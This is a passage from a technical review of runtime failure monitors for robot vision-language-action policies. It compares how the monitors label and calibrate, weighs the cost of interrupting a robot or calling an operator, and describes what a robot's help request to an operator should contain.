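| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 780 | 86.8% | 64.2% |

In simulation, what SAFE learned carried over to new tasks. Much of that advantage disappeared on the real arm, although SAFE still did better than the other monitors tested. The team suggests this is because the robot failed in more varied ways on the 13 real tasks. Successes and failures were also hard to separate in a two-dimensional plot of the real robot's internal values.

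The VLA's action-token probabilities predicted failure poorly. Four measures based on them had average ROC-AUCs between 48% and 56% on familiar simulated tasks, close to the 50% expected by chance. Measures that compare several sampled action chunks did better, but drawing ten chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

Simulated tests can also make a monitor look better than it is. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a program could perfectly separate failures from successes just by counting steps. SAFE avoids this by comparing scores at the step where the shortest run for each task ends.

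As a reference for timing, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and an error level of 15%, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms can't be reactions to a slip. They may mean that some starting scenes are difficult for the policy, which would be useful to know before the task begins. SAFE's lead over the human observers also comes partly from the labelling, because people marked a stuck robot only after a few seconds and a run that was merely too slow only at the end.

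### When does a failed run start to fail?

Suppose a robot drops a pot at step 70 of 100. SAFE's training data label all 100 steps as failing, including the 69 in which nothing had gone wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this obscures when the failure happened, because many of those early steps look just like steps in successful runs.

The training loss shows why. If a share p of the runs that pass through some situation eventually fail, the average cross-entropy loss for a score s in that situation is

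−p·log(s) − (1 − p)·log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = p. If half of those runs fail later, the best score is 0.5, even though the robot is doing nothing wrong yet. The monitor learns to forecast the outcome of the run, so its score may not rise sharply when the pot slips. Ma and colleagues show one run in which SAFE's alarm comes too early and another in which it comes too late.

Their alternative, FailureSpot, labels individual steps. Because watching every run frame by frame is slow, it first derives rough labels from the robot's actions. It combines the disagreement between consecutive chunks with the size of the movements, since a frozen arm moves very little and an erratic one moves a lot. However, the formula gives each measure of size a single weight, so it can hardly raise the score for both frozen and erratic arms. People then label, step by step, the runs for which the monitor's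 predictions are least certain, and a second round of training uses their labels. On 500 simulated runs for each of three policies, Ma and colleagues report better detection of both failed runs and failing steps.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict failures before they happened, so they chose almost the opposite labels. They trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, with every step up to the failure as a positive example and left out the steps after it. They reasoned that a monitor trained on the steps after a robot drops a pot would learn to recognize the drop only once it was too late to prevent it.

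They tested this against three other labelling methods on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with more varied tasks. The alternatives reduced early detection by 24–50% on average, and labelling the steps after the failure as positive did worst. The differences were smaller on LIBERO-10. VLA-TuG gets earlier warnings by accepting the blur that Ma and colleagues criticise. FailureSpot's labels are better suited to finding exactly when a robot went wrong.

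### A limit on missed failures

VLA-TuG predicts failures by passing the internal values of GR00T N1.7 or π0.5 through an LSTM. It has 6.6 million parameters and adds 0.12 milliseconds per step on a GPU. It also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. On skills it wasn't trained on, its top three guesses included the right kind 56% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

Podolinsky and colleagues released 3,180 annotated simulated episodes along with the monitor. A Gemini model labelled the time and type of each failure from the videos, at a cost of about one cent per failed episode. The failure times used to evaluate the monitors therefore come from a single model.

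SAFE's threshold limits false alarms only. VLA-TuG's calibration also sets a minimum share of failures that the monitor must detect at or before the moment of failure. For a threshold h, it aims for

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.1. The method, known as Learn-then-Test, tries many thresholds on the calibration runs. It keeps those whose results would be very unlikely if the threshold broke either limit. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, which warns the user before deployment that the monitor can't meet the request.

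The paper's headline result is that its bounds stayed valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the baselines. Each of the 14 runs was one complete round of training and testing. With a false-alarm limit of 15%, the method found a threshold in seven runs, and the limit held on unseen tasks in six of them, which gives the 86%. The baselines always return a threshold, so their percentages are out of all 14 runs. However, the paper's full results give 29%, not 21%, for SAFE's type of threshold at this setting.

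The method could guarantee only that the monitor would catch at least 15% of failures in time while keeping to the 15% limit on false alarms. On unseen tasks, the monitor caught 27% of failures in time on average and raised false alarms in 10% of successful runs. When the team asked for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the method found no threshold in any round.

The two limits also give a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is right. If a share p of all runs fail, the bound is

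pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

With α = 20% and β = 35%, Podolinsky and colleagues get 71%, but well over half of their calibration runs were failures. For a robot that fails in 5% of its runs, the same limits give only 8%.

### Comparing progress with the clock

A monitor can also learn from successful runs alone. In Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, the signal is how far the robot has got with its task. The team labelled each step of a successful run of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T. They then trained a linear probe to estimate this share, ζ̂, from π0.5's internal values. During a new run, the monitor compares the estimate with the average length of a successful run, μ_T:

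s_t = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ_T).

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, the robot should have 40% of the task left at step 120. If the probe estimates that 75% is left, the score is the difference, 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

The training set had 300 successful runs, and the team used a fifth of them to set the threshold. The simulated test had 600 runs across six tasks, and half of the runs failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 78.8% in simulation and 78% on six real tasks. This method is attractive for a new installation because nobody has to collect and label several hundred failures first. However, the robot needs to work at a fairly regular pace, since one that pauses for a good reason may appear to have fallen behind.

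### Plans that disagree and situations that look strange

Consecutive action chunks often overlap. When the robot executes only the first 25 of the 50 actions in a π0.7 chunk, the last 25 cover the same moments as the first 25 of the next chunk. These overlapping actions should roughly agree when the policy is following a steady plan.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, turn this into a score. They average the distance between the two sets of planned gripper positions and divide it by the range of the planned movement. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts for 0.5 when the gripper is moving 2 cm to insert a block, but only 0.05 when it is reaching 20 cm across a table. A policy may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths the score:

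s_t = 0.9·s_{t−1} + 0.1·(new disagreement).

If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score reaches only 0.41 after five chunks. The smoothing reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

VLA-FAIL's other signal is the distance between the current situation and the training data. After training the policy, the software records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last-layer values f over the training data. During a task, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

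D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

in which a deviation counts for more if the training data varied little in that direction. Flow matching would add random variation to f, so the software uses the same noise sample every time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either signal passes its threshold, and neither signal requires failed runs.

The team tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, with roughly 80 evaluation runs per policy. The table gives results for three of the tasks as the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures detected, and an area of 1 is a perfect score.

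| Task and policy | Chunk disagreement | Distance from training data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Neither signal was consistently better. Combining them protects against choosing the wrong one for a task, but the monitor then raises the false alarms of both. For π0.5 on the Blocks task, chunk disagreement alone would have been clearly better.

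### Predicting what the next movement will do

Because a scene can look normal until the gripper closes in the wrong place, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, score both the current camera image and the predicted result of the next movement. They train a detector on images from successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the target score rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, a compromise that treats early steps as mostly normal. A second network takes the proposed action chunk and the detector's internal summary of the scene, and predicts the summary after the movement. The detector scores this predicted summary too, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

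The next table compares ReAP with other monitors on LIBERO-10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so a monitor no better than chance gets 50%. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a share of the run's length. Missed failures count as 100%. All figures are averaged over five error levels from 5% to 25%. FIPER combines the novelty of the camera image with uncertainty about the action, and STAC compares overlapping chunks from several samples.

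| Policy | Monitor | Balanced accuracy | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 77.0% | 33% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE, added-up score | 68.7% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 80.8% | 81% |
| π0 | ReAP | 86.5% | 40% |
| π0 | SAFE, added-up score | 86.9% | 38% |
| π0 | STAC | 57.8% | 24% |

ReAP gave much earlier warnings than SAFE with OpenVLA, but not with π0. With π0, STAC raised alarms earlier than both, but it could hardly distinguish failures from successes, so its early alarms were poor evidence of failure.

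Prediction improved failure detection modestly. On a combined measure of accuracy and timing with OpenVLA, the image detector alone scored 0.671, the predictor alone 0.683, and the two together 0.701. Liu and colleagues also describe a concurrent system, Foresight, which detects failures from the internal features of a world model that takes the robot's actions into account.

### A second model as an observer

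Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced an earlier monitor, Sentinel, in 2024. It combined STAC with a vision-language model that answered questions about video of the robot. STAC's chunk comparison responds to erratic movement, while the vision-language model can be used to check whether the robot is making progress on its task.

Unlike a measure of smoothness, an outside model can compare the scene with the instruction, but it is slow. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their progress probe ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitors based on outside foundation models. According to Ma and colleagues, a model watching video can generally detect a mistake only after it becomes visible. It may also judge progress poorly, as ER 2 did in Google DeepMind's own test.

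### Several monitors on the same test

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the policies, tasks and definitions of failure differ. Podolinsky and colleagues ran several monitors on the same data, using their own implementations of the competing methods. They measured the share of failures detected at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score about 20%, because it would flag the same share of failures and successes.

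| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New skills | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 40.2% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 62.5% | 40.4% | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| SAFE, added-up score | 56.8% | 42.3% | 23.5% | 20.2% |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures | 71.2% | 30.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| STAC | 24.6% | 28.0% | 21.5% | not tested |
| FailureSpot | 30.4% | 20.4% | 19.6% | not tested |

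The first three columns of results are for GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-X. The figures for familiar tasks and new skills come from the same rounds. FailureSpot had no public code, so its low scores may partly reflect the reimplementation.

VLA-TuG reports a relative gain of up to 30% in early detection at matched false-positive rates. That figure comes from tests on new skills, where it scored 39.0% and SAFE's LSTM version scored 30.1%, a difference of about nine percentage points. On new tasks that used familiar skills, VLA-TuG had no advantage.

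Measuring distance from earlier runs worked best on familiar tasks but did worse than random alarms on new skills. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own simulation. A monitor based on the novelty of camera images had a ROC-AUC of 88.1% when trained on all the tasks, but 66.7% on unseen tasks. SAFE's score fell only from 93.0% to 89.6% in the same test.

The most discouraging results come from 399 real-robot runs of eight tasks, 254 of which failed, with one task held out at a time. The best monitor scored 25.8%, not far above random alarms. Moving the labelled failure times one second later eliminated its lead over SAFE. An alarm at the exact moment of failure also counts as early here, so an operator might have no time to respond even when the monitor detects a failure.

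### Failures that each signal can miss

The way each signal works suggests what it will tend to overlook.

| Signal | Failure it is suited to | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values, trained on failed runs | One that resembles earlier failures | A new kind of failure on an unfamiliar task |
| Disagreement between chunks | Shaking, or repeated changes of plan | A robot that stops smoothly, or steadily does the wrong thing |
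| Distance from training data | Trouble caused by a strange object or arm position | A mistake in a familiar scene |
| Progress compared with the clock | A stuck robot, or one that keeps retrying | The wrong task, done at a normal pace |
| Predicted result of the next movement | A bad grasp that is about to happen | Harm that appears only after the predicted movement |
| Outside vision-language model | A missing step, or the wrong object | A quick slip, or anything hidden from the camera |

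Wrong-object errors accounted for 37% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, more than any other kind. When a robot ignores a changed noun and reaches for its usual object, as in the swapped-noun trials, the scene is familiar and the chunks are likely to agree. Both of VLA-FAIL's signals could then stay low while the robot carries out the wrong task. ReAP's detector uses camera images but not the instruction, so it cannot directly check which object the person asked for.

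Operators also can't rely on these monitors alone to keep people safe, because the monitors learn from whether the robot finished its task. If an arm passes close to someone's face and then puts a cup down in the right place, the run counts as a success. SAFE's training would lower the failure score for every step, including the dangerous one.

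## Deciding whether an alarm justifies an interruption

Suppose a runtime monitor raises an alarm while a robot is moving a pot. Even if the monitor is right that the run will fail without intervention, interrupting may not help, because the pot may already be somewhere the arm can't reach. If the alarm is wrong, the interruption delays a run that was going well and may even make it fail. The decision to interrupt therefore depends on how much interrupting could help, delay or harm the run, but ROC-AUC and similar scores measure only how well a monitor predicts failure.

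### Accurate warnings that lowered success

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) showed that intervening can make an agent perform worse even when its failures are predicted accurately. The study used language-model agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as answering research questions. A second model predicted from each agent's steps whether it would fail, with a ROC-AUC of 94%. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its input. One agent answered 64% of a set of questions correctly on its own, but only about 38% when the software could undo its actions.

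Interventions rescue some runs and disrupt others. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and b the share of the other runs that it disrupts. Success then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × b,

which is positive only if p > b/(r + b). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and b about 56%, so intervening could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best-supported gain was 2.8 percentage points. At the same two rates, an agent that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points.

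The software in this experiment could undo a bad action by restoring the earlier state. A robot that has knocked over a glass can't do that, so an operator who steps in has to start with the glass already knocked over.

### Running the same moment several ways

A simulator can show what different responses to an alarm would have achieved. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, then restored saved states and continued the task from them in different ways. This produced 128,340 branches from 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 of which had failed.

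The branches compared letting the policy continue with running a fixed recovery script before the policy resumed. In the script, the arm froze, lowered and released anything it appeared to be holding, and backed away. This took 20 or 30 steps, which counted towards the run's limit of 220.

A saved state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing within the remaining steps was at least 50%. The team estimated this chance by running several branches from the state, which differed because of small random disturbances. To be cautious, they used the lower quartile of a Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½) distribution as the estimate after k successes in n branches. With four branches, a state therefore needed at least three successes. The software ran up to 16 branches from borderline states.

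The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state. For the last two rows, the team deliberately weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements.

| Policy and setting | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
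| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, allowing either response made 34 of the 66 failures recoverable. The other 32 had no saved state from which continuing or following the script was likely to work, so those runs would have needed some other kind of help even if the alarm had been perfectly timed. The script more than doubled the number of recoverable runs in the first setting but reduced it for the weakened policies, perhaps because it uses up time and may make the robot drop an object it was holding well.

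The chance to recover often passed early. Among the 14 runs that the policy could have saved by continuing, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, this state typically came 34 steps before the drop. An operator watching for the drop would therefore have responded too late to save the run by just telling the robot to carry on. A late alarm does not always mean the monitor is bad, because with OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

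### How many false alarms a reset can pay for

RESCUE also evaluates stop-and-reset, in which the robot abandons its attempt and starts again from a fresh scene. Stopping a doomed run early saves robot time. Stopping a good run costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at the break-even false-alarm rate,

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never),

where Δ = 1 + c(t_fa − T_s). All costs are in units of one reset. The values in the table are invented but close to those in the experiments.

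| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail if nobody intervenes | 0.10 |
| d | Share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of one step of robot time | 0.001 |
| T_f | Step at which failing runs end | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of the alarm in failing runs | 120 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 50 |
| T_s | Step at which the falsely stopped runs would have succeeded | 100 |
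| Δ | Cost of a reset, less the robot time saved by stopping a good run early | 0.95 |
| C_never | Average cost of completing a task if the robot never stops early | 0.236 |

C_never has to include repeated attempts. Nine attempts in ten succeed at a cost of 0.1. The tenth uses 0.22 of robot time, needs a reset, and puts the robot back where it started:

C_never = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.22 + 1 + C_never),

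which gives 0.236. The break-even rate is then

f* = (0.1/0.9) × 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.95 + 0.236) ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75%.

In 1,000 runs, this monitor catches 80 of the 100 failures and saves 0.1 resets each time, or eight in total. Each false alarm wastes about 1.19 resets, so seven false alarms among the 900 good runs are enough to cancel that saving. The margin is narrow because a failed run needs a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only the last 100 steps.

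The allowable false-alarm rate would not be much higher for a perfect detector. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that a detector that identifies every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in at most 2.78–3.32% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, and 2.02–2.39% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have taken.

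The team tuned a simple real monitor for a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for some time, and it was well outside its limits.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs in which it raised an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of those alarms | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

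With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on these alarms raised the cost of each completed task by the equivalent of 0.0835 resets, about 28% more than never stopping. Valuing robot time five times as highly reduced the increase to 0.0551 resets, but acting on the alarms still cost more than never stopping.

Some of the other monitors added less to the cost, in one case only 0.0235 resets, but the team found no clear evidence that any of them had a lower cost than never intervening in these two settings. Across all the conditions tested, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual standards of detection accuracy or timing, but none of the 15 checks on whether acting on their alarms had a lower cost than never intervening. Many of these checks overlap, so they don't amount to 90 independent tests. When the team tuned the thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response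 produced no alarms in the test runs.

Replacing the reset with the recovery script cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear benefit in the two main settings. A monitor modelled on SAFE saved money in three of six tests with the weakened policies, and saved the most where 34% of runs failed. As in the experiments with language-model agents, interrupting is more likely to save money when the robot fails often.

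### When a failure breaks something

All 262 failures in RESCUE were timeouts, in which the simulated robot used up its 220 steps, and the cost model included no damage. The trade-off between interrupting the operator and risking a failure is different for a robot that could drop a glass jar.

The published formula has no term for damage, but it is easy to add one. In this extension, which is not part of RESCUE, a failure that runs to its end also does damage worth D resets, and stopping at the alarm avoids it:

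f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × [c(T_f − t_d) + D] / (Δ + C_never).

C_never rises too, because a robot that never stops early pays for all the damage. With D = 5 and the other values unchanged,

C_never = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.22 + 1 + 5)) / 0.9 = 0.791,

f* = (0.1/0.9) × 0.8 × (0.1 + 5) / (0.95 + 0.791) ≈ 0.26.

With jars, the same monitor on the same robot is worth using even if it raises false alarms in up to 26% of successful runs. A false-alarm rate of 7% would therefore be acceptable with jars but too high with foam blocks. The 26% limit assumes that every alarm comes before the damage. If half of them come after the jar has broken, the average damage avoided falls to 2.5 resets and the break-even rate to about 13%.

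A threshold tuned to a standard false-alarm rate such as 5% can be far too loose for one job and far too strict for another. Whoever installs the robot has to estimate how serious its failures would be, and may need different thresholds for different objects.

### Calling a person costs something else

Calling an operator can save an attempt that a reset would end, but it takes a person's attention. If the alarm is false, the operator can look at the scene and let the robot carry on. If the alarm is true, the operator may still save the attempt and avoid the reset.

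A rough model, again not from RESCUE, shows how sensitive the decision is to the price of that attention. Let a call cost h resets, including the time the robot waits, and let the operator rescue a share g of the failing runs that the monitor catches. Assume that a rescued run takes as long as it would have taken to time out, and leave out damage. Then

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × [g(1 + C_never) − h] / h.

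With the original values and g = 0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 46% if a call is a tenth as burdensome as a reset, and about 2% if it is half as burdensome. If a call is more than 0.62 times as burdensome as a reset, it isn't worth making even with no false alarms.

The average time that people spend helping a robot can be hard to estimate because a few incidents may account for most of it. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), which measured a real robot practising with cubes, counted human time separately from robot time. It reports 2.3 seconds of human time per success under one retry rule and 10.4 seconds under another. Most of the second figure came from cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. Someone who timed only a few ordinary calls would probably have missed these incidents.

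Some responses to an alarm are much less disruptive than calling an operator. In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the policy recomputes the rest of its action chunk after an alarm while the arm keeps moving, so an unnecessary alarm causes little more than one extra computation. In simulated kitchens, the robot succeeded in 27.6% of tasks when it recomputed at regular intervals and 31.5% when a monitor triggered the recomputation, with about ten computations per run in both cases. Further changes, including a memory of earlier progress, raised the success rate to 36.1%. CheckVLA's alarm threshold, like SAFE's, limits only false alarms, and its guarantee ends with the first intervention in a run.

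A robot could try a quick correction like this first and call an operator only if the trouble continues, as long as the delay doesn't make the situation worse.

### Act on a guess, or ask?

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out when a robot should act on its own diagnosis of a failed attempt rather than ask a helper who sometimes makes mistakes. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, and a wrong one adds 10. Asking a question carries a penalty of 3. The helper answers correctly 80% of the time, vaguely 15% and wrongly 5%. After a vague answer, the robot uses its own diagnosis.

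If that diagnosis is right with probability q, the expected costs are

acting: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 11 = 11 − 10q,

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10q) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5q.

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when q, the probability that the robot is right, is 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, for an expected loss of 5.4 instead of 7.0. One that is right 80% of the time should act, for an expected loss of 3.0 instead of 4.8. If a question adds a loss of 1, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82% sure to be right. That threshold falls to 24% if a question adds 6, and if it adds 10 the robot should never ask.

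Pathak and Krishna then gave six open vision-language models camera images of failed simulated tasks and told them these costs. For failed grasps, the models they studied most closely diagnosed the cause correctly about a third of the time, so those models should have asked when a question cost 1 or 3 and acted when it cost 6 or 10. None of the six followed this pattern. Three always asked, whatever the cost, and another asked in only 19–29% of cases. The models' stated confidence didn't indicate when they were right, either. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on a model's measured accuracy and on explicit costs. Their tests included only 35 or 36 episodes for each type of failure and none of the largest commercial models.

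A robot can also diagnose a failed grasp from its own force sensors, which takes less effort than asking a person. A classifier identified the cause 98.6% of the time from the force readings, compared with about 55% from camera images. Four of the six models improved when they received the force readings as text, even without the images. A robot that drops a box because the box is too heavy should therefore check its wrist sensor before interrupting an operator.

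### Too many alerts and too few

The costs discussed so far were values that researchers assumed. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) measured some of them with 20 people in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Each person supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area and checked photographs of objects it had detected. Spot used ordinary navigation software, not a VLA, and people helped it by placing a waypoint on a map.

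Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never sent an alert. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert after moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, it used a rule that a network had learned in simulation. The network was also trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped.

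| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People found the session without alerts the most demanding. If a robot never asks for help, its operator has to keep checking whether it is stuck. Under the fixed rules, more than half of the alerts led to no useful intervention. The learned rule sent about a third fewer alerts, and the team explored more ground.

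However, participants did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful or report trusting the robot more. Most participants were new to this work, and ten minutes is too short to show how people respond after weeks of unnecessary alerts. Still, the study is good evidence that predicting whether help will work, as well as whether the robot is in trouble, can lead to fewer and better requests.

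### Certifying a threshold on finished tasks

A user who can't put a number on how bad each outcome would be may prefer to set a tolerable failure rate and have the robot ask as little as possible within that limit. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this called R2-VLA.

It builds on a VLA that looks up four similar moments from recorded demonstrations and uses them as examples. A small added network takes the VLA's internal values and estimates how far its next action chunk â is from the chunk a that an expert would choose. During training, the true distance is

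u = √( average of ((â − a)/σ)² ),

where the average covers every number in the chunk and σ is the usual spread of that kind of number. If every number is off by one σ, u is 1. The training data include misleading examples, such as a similar-looking scene with a different goal, so that the network learns to estimate when the examples will lead the VLA astray.

In use, the network produces an estimate û at each decision step, and the robot compares it with a threshold λ:

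- if û ≤ λ, the robot acts on its own
- if û > λ, it asks, and carries out the expert's action.

To choose λ, the team used Learn-then-Test, the method behind VLA-TuG's thresholds. They ran complete tasks with each candidate threshold, including the expert's help, and counted the failures. Suppose F of N runs fail and the user allows a failure rate of ε. The software calculates how likely F or fewer failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε:

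P(B ≤ F), where B follows a Binomial(N, ε) distribution.

A very small value is evidence that the true rate is below ε. But when many thresholds are tested, one may get a very small value by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted error probability δ equally among the K candidate thresholds, so a threshold passes only if its value is at most δ/K. The software then picks the passing threshold with the lowest help rate.

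Suppose 20 candidate thresholds are each tested in 200 calibration runs, with an allowed failure rate of 10% and a total error probability of 5%. A candidate passes if the probability of seeing so few failures at a true failure rate of 10% is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Eight failures give a probability of 0.0014, which passes, and nine give 0.0035, which doesn't. To be certified, a threshold therefore has to fail in no more than 4% of its calibration runs. With only one candidate, 12 failures would be acceptable. Testing 20 candidates also takes 4,000 runs with an expert available throughout, which is easy in a simulator but hard elsewhere.

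In return, the guarantee covers finished tasks, whereas KnowNo's covers only plans.

### What R2-VLA gained by asking

The experiments used four groups of LIBERO tasks, ten candidate thresholds, 200 calibration runs and a 5% error probability. The help rate here is the share of decision steps on which the robot asked for help.

| VLA | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate, steps |
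|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The gains range from 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from asking at the right moments. With π0-FAST, a robot that asked equally often but at random succeeded in 65.5% of tasks, only 2.7 points more than without help. A robot that used the spread of the VLA's own action probabilities to decide when to ask succeeded in 70.2% of tasks, but it asked on 59.1% of steps.

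R2-VLA met its certified success target in 11 of 12 combinations of VLA and task group, and missed the other by 1.1 points. The targets were modest, at 65–80% for most tasks and only 35–40% for the longest ones. On those long tasks, π0-FAST asked for help on 66.3% of steps and met the target even though it finished only 42.7% of the time.

The test runs may also have differed from the calibration runs. With these settings and a target of 80%, a threshold passes only if at most 25 of the 200 calibration runs fail, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the evaluation with that target, π0-FAST's success rates on the three task groups were between 78.9% and 83.2%. Picking the best of ten thresholds inflates the calibration results somewhat, which may explain part of the difference. If the calibration runs were also easier than the test runs, the guarantee would not strictly apply.

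More calibration data reduced the number of questions. π0-FAST asked on 55.1% of steps with 50 calibration runs and on 45.9% with 400, while its success rate stayed at about 72%. A small calibration set gives weak evidence, so only cautious thresholds pass. The team also added the expert's corrections to the robot's memory, which changes how the robot behaves, so the threshold has to be recalibrated.

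### Delay, human error and harm

The expert in these tests was another trained policy, not a person. Its training data included the demonstrations reserved for evaluating the robot. R2-VLA treats the expert's action as correct when training the uncertainty score, and the robot carries out that action whenever it asks for help.

Human corrections are less dependable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised simulated robots on three tasks and intervened when they thought it necessary. By the study's measure of action quality, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Calibration can allow for imperfect help, but only if the people who help during calibration are like the future operators, so a threshold certified with an expert program doesn't carry over to a tired operator.

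The program also answered immediately. A person has to notice the request, understand the scene and respond, and may be busy with another robot. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, RESCUE's recovery script was likely to work only until a median of step 64. At 20 steps a second, an alarm at step 50 would leave the operator 0.7 seconds. The robot can often gain time by holding still, but that won't stop a jar from rolling off the table or a pan from overheating. If the robot asks at half of its decision steps, as π0-FAST did, waiting for a person each time would take up most of the task.

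Neither RESCUE nor R2-VLA measures harm to people. The formula can reasonably count a broken jar as a number of resets, but not an injury. Raising D would justify more false alarms without making the monitor better at catching failures. With d = 0.8, the monitor would still miss one in five dangerous failures.

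## What the operator is told and can do

An operator who receives the message "Robot 4 needs help" has to find the right camera, work out what the robot was doing and guess what went wrong before they can help. RFM-1's message about the poor grasp was better because it included the problem and a request for suggestions, but it left out which grasps had already failed and how long the robot could wait.

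### What a help request should contain

The operator needs to know what the robot tried, what is wrong, what the robot needs and how long it can wait. Software gets this information from sources that vary in reliability.

| Part of the request | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot tried | "Two grips on the rim of the white bowl" | The log of commands |
| What is wrong | "The bowl slipped both times" | Sensors, or a model's guess |
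| What the robot needs | "Choose another grip, or take over" | The list of replies the robot can act on |
| How long it can wait | "The bowl is on the counter, so there is no hurry" | An estimate from the state of the scene |

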